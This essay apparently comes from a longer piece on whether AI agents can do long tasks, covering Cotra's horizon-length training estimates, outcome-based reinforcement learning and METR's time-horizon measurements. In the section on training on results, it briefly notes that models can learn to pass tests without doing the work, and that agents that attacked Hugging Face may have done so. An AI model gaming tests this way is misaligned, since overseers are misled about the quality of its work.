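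Her answer depends heavily on the effective horizon length, the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains that for a language model, one subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, about as many as a person reads in a second.

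In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra gave examples of how long a single data point can take. A language model guesses a word and gets feedback at once. A model that plays StarCraft gets feedback after ten minutes, when it wins or loses. A student may work on a maths problem for an hour before she checks the answer at the back of the book, and an animal may live for years before it either reproduces or doesn't.

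Cotra distinguished the horizon from ordinary noise. A model that labels pictures and finds out only one time in a hundred whether it was right needs many more pictures, but computers can process them all at once. By contrast, the steps of making coffee have to happen in order before anyone can taste the result. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but by her account horizons had already grown from seven seconds for Atari games in 2015 to between five and ten minutes for Dota and StarCraft in 2020.

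Her formula for the cost of training is

training computation = F × H × KP^α

where F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and KP^α is the number of samples it takes to train a model with P weights. K and α are constants that she estimated from earlier models.

For a transformative model, F was about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and the number of samples is very roughly 10¹⁴. Training then takes about 10³⁰ × H operations. That is 10³⁰ operations if feedback comes after one second, and 3,600 times as many if it comes after an hour and nothing else changes. A month of work on the booking system is about 167 hours, or 600,000 seconds, so training on tasks of that length would take about 6 × 10³⁵ operations.

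In one of her smaller examples, Cotra considered a model with about 3 billion weights that would learn to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour, training it would take around 65 billion hour-long sessions by her formula and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. With feedback every second, training the same model would cost about $60,000. She thought the higher price might explain why nobody had trained such a model.

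The horizon of a transformative task was her biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore divided the range into three bands and weighted each by the probability that training in that band was the cheapest approach that would work.

| Band | Effective horizon length | Typical value | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
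| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |

Twelve 24-hour days are about seven working weeks, and the booking system falls in the medium band. Another 25% of the weight went to estimates based on a human lifetime, the human genome and all of animal evolution. This brings the total to the 90% given in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, and the remaining 10% was for the possibility that none of these routes would work.

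Cotra combined all this with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### How many long examples a model needs

Cotra guessed that models with short horizons could still automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service, routine programming and booking dental appointments.

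Cotra took long horizons seriously for a reason close to Byrnes's and Patel's concern about learning on the job. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and existing methods were far less efficient. DeepMind's StarCraft program had trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a professional trains for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a much better learning method by hand, so they would probably have to train a model to learn quickly. Evolution had produced such learners by selecting among animals over whole generations, so her starting guess for the horizon was months or years.

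She also listed several ways to shorten it. A human expert can approve a good step without waiting to see how the project turns out, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. A model could learn short pieces of reasoning and combine them. Skills it learns on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. And the part that takes a long time to learn may be simple.

Cotra illustrated the last possibility with a simulated creature that has to learn to control a complicated body and also to keep walking left for 10,000 steps to get its reward. The walking is hard to learn but gives feedback at every step. The choice of direction gives feedback only at the end, but it is one simple fact. If the creature needs N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

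(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short examples and 100 long ones, this comes to about two steps, even though the task takes 10,000.

People disagreed about how many long jobs a model has to practise, and the same calculation shows why that number matters. Suppose a model trains mostly on text, with feedback every second, and partly on month-long jobs. If one sample in a hundred is a month-long job, the average horizon is about 6,000 seconds, and training costs 6,000 times as much as it would on text alone. If one sample in a million is a month-long job, training costs only 60% more. The cost of training a model for long-range agency therefore depends far less on the length of the jobs than on how many of them it has to practise, and in 2020 nobody had good evidence about that number.

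Cotra heard people argue for both extremes. Some expected text prediction to teach a model nearly everything it needed, so that a little extra training would be enough. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the training would have to be on long tasks. Cotra at first found the second view intuitive but ended up very uncertain. She thought that differing intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

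### Shah and Kokotajlo

Two early readers of the report argued about this in online comments. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, had written a detailed summary of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had reviewed it under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post announcing it. He called it the best thing ever written on the subject, though he thought she had set the computation requirements too high.

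| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Shah | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned with a very short horizon, and thought an improved version might be enough for some transformative tasks. Shah called "horizon length of GPT-3" a type error because, in his view, a horizon is a property of a task. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks, none longer than its window of 2,048 tokens, and its training text amounted to over 100 million examples of that length. Shah wanted the concept to explain why a good personal assistant should arrive later than a good summariser, even if both start from the same text predictor.

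Kokotajlo replied by quoting Cotra's definition, which concerns the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. Shah conceded that the wording supported this reading. He attributed the wording to the report's assumption that a model trains for a single task, which makes the task's horizon and the training's horizon the same. The two horizons differ when a company trains a model on text first and on something else afterwards, which is how companies now build agents.

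They mostly agreed on the practical question. Kokotajlo pointed out that a short average horizon still allows a lot of practice at making and carrying out plans over days. Shah recalled making a similar argument to Cotra, that nearly all the training could be text prediction, followed by a round of practice on the long task that needed comparatively little compute. This was an important reason for the weight he put on short horizons. He also thought the long band was too pessimistic about research. A scientist who needs a full working year to produce one result spends about 7 million seconds on it, which is near the bottom of the band.

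Each had also tried putting all the weight on the short band in his own version of the model. This moved Shah's median date about ten years earlier, to 2041, and Kokotajlo's to 2031. Their dates still differed by ten years, so their other assumptions made about as much difference as the horizon did.

### Training on results

From about 2024, companies made much heavier use of outcome-based reinforcement learning, especially in programming and tool use. This method trains a model on the results of its own actions. Cotra had sketched something like it in 2020, when she suggested rewarding a code-writing model based on whether its code ran, whether it passed tests, and what human reviewers thought of it.

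Companies differ in the details and keep many of them private, but a simple version for software repair works like this:

1. Developers collect faults that programmers have already fixed, along with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. They hide the tests from the model.
2. The scaffold gives the model the faulty code and a description of the problem. The model reads files, makes changes and runs commands in the usual loop until it decides that it has finished.
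3. The scaffold repeats this, say eight times. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random.
4. A program runs the hidden tests on each result and gives it a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
5. The program subtracts the average score. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
6. The training procedure changes the weights to make everything the model wrote in the successful attempts a little more likely, and everything it wrote in the failed ones a little less likely. Then it moves on to another fault.

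If r_i is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the average score and p(y_i) is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in that attempt, the change is

change in weights ∝ Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log p(y_i)

where ∇ log p(y_i) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make attempt i more likely.

Text prediction had no equivalent of this. If rerunning a failed command with the right file name leads to a pass, the training makes the model more likely to do that again. It can also strengthen the habits of checking work before handing it in and returning to the original instruction after a distraction, without anyone having to describe them.

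The method is crude because each attempt gets only one score. A pointless detour in a successful run gets as much credit as the step that fixed the fault, and it takes many more runs to tell the two apart. This problem gets worse as tasks get longer. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later look at Cotra's assumption, notes that the training signal becomes noisier as the horizon grows, and that removing the noise takes proportionally more samples.

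The method also cannot improve a model when every attempt fails, because all the scores are then equal. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete a 500-step task about once in 150 attempts, which takes a lot of computation but is workable. A network that started with random weights would never succeed. Text prediction makes the later training practical because it produces a model that is already good enough to succeed occasionally.

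An attempt of 20,000 tokens takes about an hour of subjective time, as Cotra measures it. A million such attempts would come to 20 billion tokens, about a fifteenth of the text that GPT-3 was trained on. The 10¹⁴ attempts in Cotra's estimate would come to almost 7 million times GPT-3's training text. No company could have trained a model on anything close to that much text, so models must have learned what they can now do on long tasks from far fewer long attempts.

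### A faster trend since 2024

In 2025 METR suggested that outcome-based reinforcement learning might explain why the time horizon, a measure METR uses, had been growing faster since 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that a finished model can complete, so it differs from Cotra's measure, which concerns feedback during training.

In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes, METR said the faster growth was hard to tell from noise. It might also be a one-time boost, since companies had only just begun to train for agency and would have made the easiest improvements first. In that case, growth would slow once those ran out. On balance, METR still expected such training to make growth faster than it had been from 2019 to 2024.

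Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, links the change around 2024 to another possible cause, test-time compute. This means letting a model write out long reasoning before it answers. Its effect is hard to separate from that of outcome-based training, because companies use that training to teach models to reason at length.

AI Futures Project used Cotra's concept to explain why agents had been so poor at long tasks. It guessed that a model's training might be 90% text prediction, 9% simple programming problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. A company can't have an AI practise founding a business a billion times a day. Even playing a billion video games, at ten hours each, would take ten billion hours. People need far fewer examples, and they also inherit the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

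### Whether the doubters were right

The doubters were largely right that text prediction alone would not produce a good agent. The scaffolds of 2023 were not enough. The large improvements came after models were trained directly on the results of their actions, which is roughly what nostalgebraist had asked for. The evidence that this training caused the improvements is only moderate, since other things about the models changed too. But the experiment with running totals also suggests that it did, because self-conditioning disappeared in the models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

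The claim about cost has held up much worse, at least for programming. The network's basic design stayed the same, and most of what an agent needs to know still comes from text. Companies largely did what Kokotajlo and Shah described, training models mostly on short horizons and adding some longer practice. Cotra's own example of a skill that might need an hour-long horizon was learning an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 Astra now does this very well on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, though its training may have included many similar games.

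However, programming is unusually quick to practise, because tests can grade in minutes a repair that takes a person a day. The tests are one of Cotra's shortcuts, a quick substitute for the real result, and training on them works only as well as they measure that result. Poor software can pass the tests, and a model that finds a way to pass them without doing the work gets the same reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have learned to pursue scores this way.

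Nobody has a comparable test for a research paper. Training can automatically reward an agent for getting an experiment to run. But someone would have to judge the finished research to reward the two NeurIPS agents for abandoning a failed approach. Cotra's worry may still hold for this kind of work.

Dividing up the work helps with some long projects. Astral Codex Ten points out that many employees at AI companies probably stay for less than a year, yet the companies complete projects that take longer than that. So an AI may never need to practise on year-long tasks. But somebody still has to divide the project sensibly and notice when part of it has gone wrong.

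### Cotra's estimates and today's models

Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and a comment under *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* notes that Epoch AI's data had no estimates for reasoning models. Growth rates still allow a rough estimate. According to Astral Codex Ten, training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations. Since then, the computation available for the largest training runs has grown 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms have made each operation three times as useful every year. The second and third rows below show the result of six years of growth at those rates.

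| | Operations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 10²³ |
| Largest training run in 2026 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| The same run, in operations of 2020 quality | 1.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Cotra's short band | 10³¹ |
| Cotra's medium band | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Cotra's long band | 10³⁸ |

Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, so the third row is the right comparison. Its figure is about 70 times lower than her short band and 200,000 times lower than her medium band, although current models can do programming tasks that take people many hours.

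She was estimating the training for a much more capable model, so this doesn't mean that her figure was 200,000 times too high. Her transformative model would make the economy grow ten times as fast, and she assumed that it would need somewhat more computing power than a human brain. Much of the 3 × 10³⁴ comes from that assumed size. A smaller model that repairs software for hours at a time could need far less training without contradicting her estimate. The comparison does show that a model can become useful over long runs well before anyone can afford the training she had in mind.

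The post about reasoning models gives a rule of thumb that ten times the training computation goes with tasks about five times as long. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks would take about 1,500 times the computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that OpenAI's total computation for research and training grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon between 2018 and 2025. If that held, the same increase in task length would take only 167 times the computation. Neither figure isolates the computation needed for practice on long tasks, since most of the extra computation went into larger models, more text and experiments. Any two quantities that grow steadily will also be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

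Cotra's dates now look too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which is unrelated to horizons. She expected about 30% a year, based largely on one paper about image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. The actual figure was about 200%. By 2022 she had moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. A later analyst put the measured growth rates into an updated version of her model and got 2030.

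Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered, since the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out and steady growth soon makes up for a large difference in price. If training with an hour between rewards costs 3,600 times as much as training with a second between them, the combined growth rate that Cotra's model implied, about 3.6-fold a year, would make up the difference in a little over six years. At the actual rate of 10.7-fold, it would take three and a half. The higher cost would therefore have delayed capable agents by a few years, provided that spending kept growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

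## How long a task models can complete

Another way to test this doubt is to give models longer and longer tasks and see which ones they complete. METR expresses the results as a time horizon, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the same work. People often cite the chart of these horizons when arguing about when AI will do most office work, partly because it puts GPT-3 and the agents of 2026 on one scale. But METR's tasks don't test some of the abilities that doubters thought models lacked.

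### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. No existing test was both easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for one from 2025, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest tasks are single steps of a programmer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research problems that keep an expert busy for eight hours or more. The first version had about 170 tasks.
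2. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It ignores failed attempts, and for some tasks it has only an estimate of the time.
3. A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
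4. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate, plotted against the logarithm of the human time.
5. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon, and the point where it crosses 80% is its 80% time horizon.

If t is the time a person needs, the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S is the chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an h of four hours and a β of 1 completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Setting S to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

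t₈₀ = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a tenth of it when β is 0.6, because a lower β makes the curve flatter.

Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR can't measure one. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of its method, one of the paper's main authors estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

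### From nine seconds to sixteen hours

METR publishes its current figures on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which doesn't cover every model release. The values for GPT-3.5, o1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in this table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which gives rounded values from METR's chart.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
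|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing differ. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By these new estimates, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

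The horizon grows about 3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. So a forecast depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the revised figures, put the new pace at about tenfold a year. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly.

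In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 14 and a half hours in February to about 12. The correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and from 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

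The intervals are so wide because METR needs tasks that a model can't do to locate the point where it starts to fail, and METR was running out of such tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. When Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, METR again warned that measurements at that level were noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. This series therefore can't show whether progress sped up in 2026.

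METR published a further update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful.

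### Ord's half-life

A time horizon is a slightly odd idea. If a model can do eight hours of work, it isn't obvious why it can't do sixteen by working for eight hours twice. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the agent's half-life, its chance of completing a task of length t is

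S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

This is the formula behind the compounding-error argument, with minutes of human work in place of steps. The chance of success halves with every additional T minutes. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life T is the same thing as the 50% horizon, and the other horizons follow from it. The 80% horizon is

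T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 T

The 90% horizon is about a seventh of T, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so its 90% horizon would be 44 minutes and its 99.9% horizon 25 seconds. By this calculation, an agent that can complete half a day's work about half the time is still unfit for any job where a mistake is intolerable.

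Ord's curve fitted METR's data from early 2025 about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, which is consistent with the 0.322 that Ord's curve predicts, given the noise. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, which is roughly what the doubters had claimed.

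People seemed to do better than a constant half-life predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant half-life would give them about a 6% success rate on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing their mistakes. Ord pointed out that the result could also arise because METR pooled people of different abilities. The weaker ones already fail on shorter tasks, so the successes on long tasks come mostly from the stronger ones.

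### The gap at 80%

The half-life model has fitted later agents poorly. It predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it would have predicted 280 minutes, but METR's figure was 63. Under the model, an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would have a half-life of 84 minutes and complete only 9% of tasks that take a person 289 minutes, yet Opus 4.5 completed about half of them. Recent models therefore fail more often on fairly short tasks, and succeed more often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict.

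METR, however, reads both horizons off the same fitted curve rather than measuring the 80% horizon separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at the longest tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR acknowledges in its January note. The gap between the horizons therefore reflects the slope of the whole curve, which is much flatter than a half-life implies.

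One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Getting started might be the hard part, since an agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools has less left to get wrong. Ord came to accept this view in 2026, writing that agents probably don't have a half-life and that their rate of failure declines during a task. If he is right, the compounding-error argument is wrong that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

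The other explanation is that some tasks are simply harder than others of the same length, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is

S(t) = 0.4 × 2^(−t/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−t/1200)

with t in minutes. This falls to 80% at 28 minutes and to 50% at about 317. Those are close to the figures for Opus 4.5, although the imaginary agent has a constant rate of failure on every single task.

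Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce METR's curve exactly, and so can a mixture in which the agent becomes more likely to fail as each task goes on. More data of the same kind could not settle which mixture produced the curve.

Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Suppose an agent completes half of all four-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if the agent has an even chance on every task, but half of the time if it can always do half of the tasks and never the other half. METR's data look more like the second case. In an analysis that Zhao cites, an agent's runs of a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

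Zhao uses the share of pairs in which both runs succeed to estimate whether failure becomes more or less likely over the course of a task. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the results are evidence against a failure rate that declines or stays constant on average. The finding is the opposite of Ord's revised view, but it depends on several assumptions that the data can't verify. For the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also acknowledges that human time may be only a loose measure of difficulty.

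The consistency between runs suggests that many failures come from something in the task that the agent can't do, and fewer from random slips. If so, agents would be more likely to finish long jobs made of familiar parts. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to vary the length of one task while keeping everything else the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

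### What a sixteen-hour task requires

A time horizon of 16 hours means that a model has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours. People often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 16 hours, a reading METR rejects in its January note. When a model does complete a task, it is usually much faster than a person, who may spend some of those hours reading documentation that the model already knows from training.

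One of METR's longest tasks is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without processing any of them twice. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts needed an average of 23 hours 37 minutes for it, and that the complete specification is 3,000 words long. That is twice what fits in GPT-3's context window, but under half a per cent of a million-token window. The agent needs to keep track of its own code and test results, but the instructions contain all the client's requirements from the start, and these don't change during the task.

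The booking system takes a month, which is also the threshold METR chose for economically transformative AI (167 working hours). According to AI Futures Project, METR picked a month partly because new employees need about that long to learn how a company works and start being useful. But METR's tasks hardly test that kind of learning. They are self-contained and require no knowledge of a particular company or codebase, and in January 2026 none of them involved a multi-turn conversation with a person. An agent could in principle reach a one-month horizon on such tasks and still forget what the dentist told it three weeks earlier.

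The results also depend on the type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer screen, largely because models had trouble seeing what was on it. Its January note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with how often the models succeeded, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. The January note's author writes that he still doesn't know why.

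Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost worthless as a guide to whether AI will replace workers. He lists differences that METR itself acknowledges between its tasks and real ones. A program scores all the tasks, so none can require a value judgment. No other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a single mistake. This last difference matters for compounding errors, because an agent that can always undo its mistakes will look much more reliable than one that has to take irreversible actions, such as sending emails to patients. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

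METR fairly answers the complaint about the timing by noting that its tasks range from about a second to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a large error in the human times would hardly alter the trend. This answer is weaker for the last two years, because the times for most of the longest tasks are estimates. If those estimates are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged the recent acceleration.

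METR rated its tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as irreversible mistakes or the lack of a clear sign of success. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. This suggests that messy work is harder for models but not beyond them. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and work that passes an automated test can still be unacceptable. In another METR study, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

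Even if these objections are right, language models can act coherently over many steps. GPT-3's horizon was nine seconds, but a model that writes and debugs a payment system has to choose hundreds of actions in a sensible order. METR's tasks barely test whether a model can remember earlier weeks or learn on the job.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents' success rates on the company's own research generally rose between January and July. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. METR's agents get no such help. An intervention could be a reply to a minor question or a correction that saved the whole project, so the figure doesn't show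 how much of the work the agents did. Still, "completes a six-hour task" is a generous description when the agent usually needed human help.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November with estimates of how often agents complete tasks on their own.

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By these numbers, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was perhaps two or three hours, while METR had already measured at least sixteen hours for a model from the spring. But agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on the shorter ones. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, about as fast as METR's original trend or faster. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training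 runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws a harsher conclusion from these data and similar data from Google. He calculates that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, so the gap between them is widening.

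Differences in how tasks are timed and scored can explain part of the gap. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, and an expert who already knows it may work up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, they will be much shorter than METR's for the same task. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but the right adjustment is uncertain, and vague requests are a normal part of a job. Even after allowing a factor of ten for expertise, agents would still do three or four times worse on real work than the chart suggests.

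Other tests on real work have had similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

METR has also tried measuring long efforts in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which human volunteers had already improved dozens of times. People spend roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 and Claude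 Opus 4.8 achieved about 1% and 1.5%, and the six models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents therefore gained less from a bigger budget than people did, which fits the earlier finding that more time helps people on hard tasks but soon stops helping agents. The trial covered only one task, and newer models may do better.

### Erdil's case for slower progress

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, accepted that AI would eventually automate all the work people can do remotely, but thought this would take about 20 years. He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. He based his case on economics more than on any missing ability. Wages for such work total perhaps $20 trillion a year worldwide. Sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the leading supplier, would reach that level in seven or eight years if they kept growing at their recent average rate. Erdil expected the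 growth to slow long before that, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

Erdil's argument about long tasks concerns cost. Evolution made people very good at tasks such as seeing, moving and handling messy situations, but did not prepare them for others, such as arithmetic. Arithmetic was easy to automate, while the tasks people evolved to do have been hard to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the kind of web research that agents do. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking on longer work that needs more context. An agent that can do a month's work might then cost as much as the person it replaces.

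OpenAI's own spending partly supports this. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, which would come to about $600,000 over a working year. But its researchers were also increasing their use quickly, and in a survey the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. High costs evidently don't stop companies from using agents when the work is valuable enough, though they would matter more to a small business such as a dentist's office.

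Erdil also thought that AI research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work. He argued that real research is messy and needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas. He therefore expected that progress would not accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. That prediction already looks doubtful. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) adds that human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants.

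Anthropic had METR redact some of the evidence, and two economists whom Naam mentions think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. If METR is right, though, AI can speed up research considerably before it can do long research projects by itself, so slow progress on long-range agency wouldn't guarantee slow progress overall.

### Skills that work at any length

The main opposing argument is that the time horizon will eventually grow faster than any steady doubling. AI Futures Project starts by observing that people don't seem to have horizons of this kind. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor one can write neither. People complete a long project by treating it as a series of smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by programming a website, then raising money, then hiring people, and regrouping when something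 failed. He needed ordinary skills, along with general ones such as planning, remembering, and noticing what he had to learn next, rather than a special skill for twenty-year tasks.

If an agent acquires those general skills, they should work for a project of any length. Extending its horizon from one year to a hundred thousand years would then take fewer new abilities than extending it from one second to one day, although the factor is similar. Each doubling should therefore be easier than the last. METR's paper points out that an AI that can do everything expert humans can do, at some success rate, has by definition an infinite horizon at that rate. So if anyone ever builds one, the trend must at some point have become faster than exponential.

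*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecast from the same group, builds this into its calculations. Suppose that the first doubling takes d months and that each one takes a fraction r of the time the one before it took. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r)

If the horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. At 95% it takes 80 months, and if every doubling takes the same time, it never happens. METR's data could not distinguish 90% from 95%. According to its January note, reasonable values for a similar setting in the forecast move the date when AI can do all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2050.

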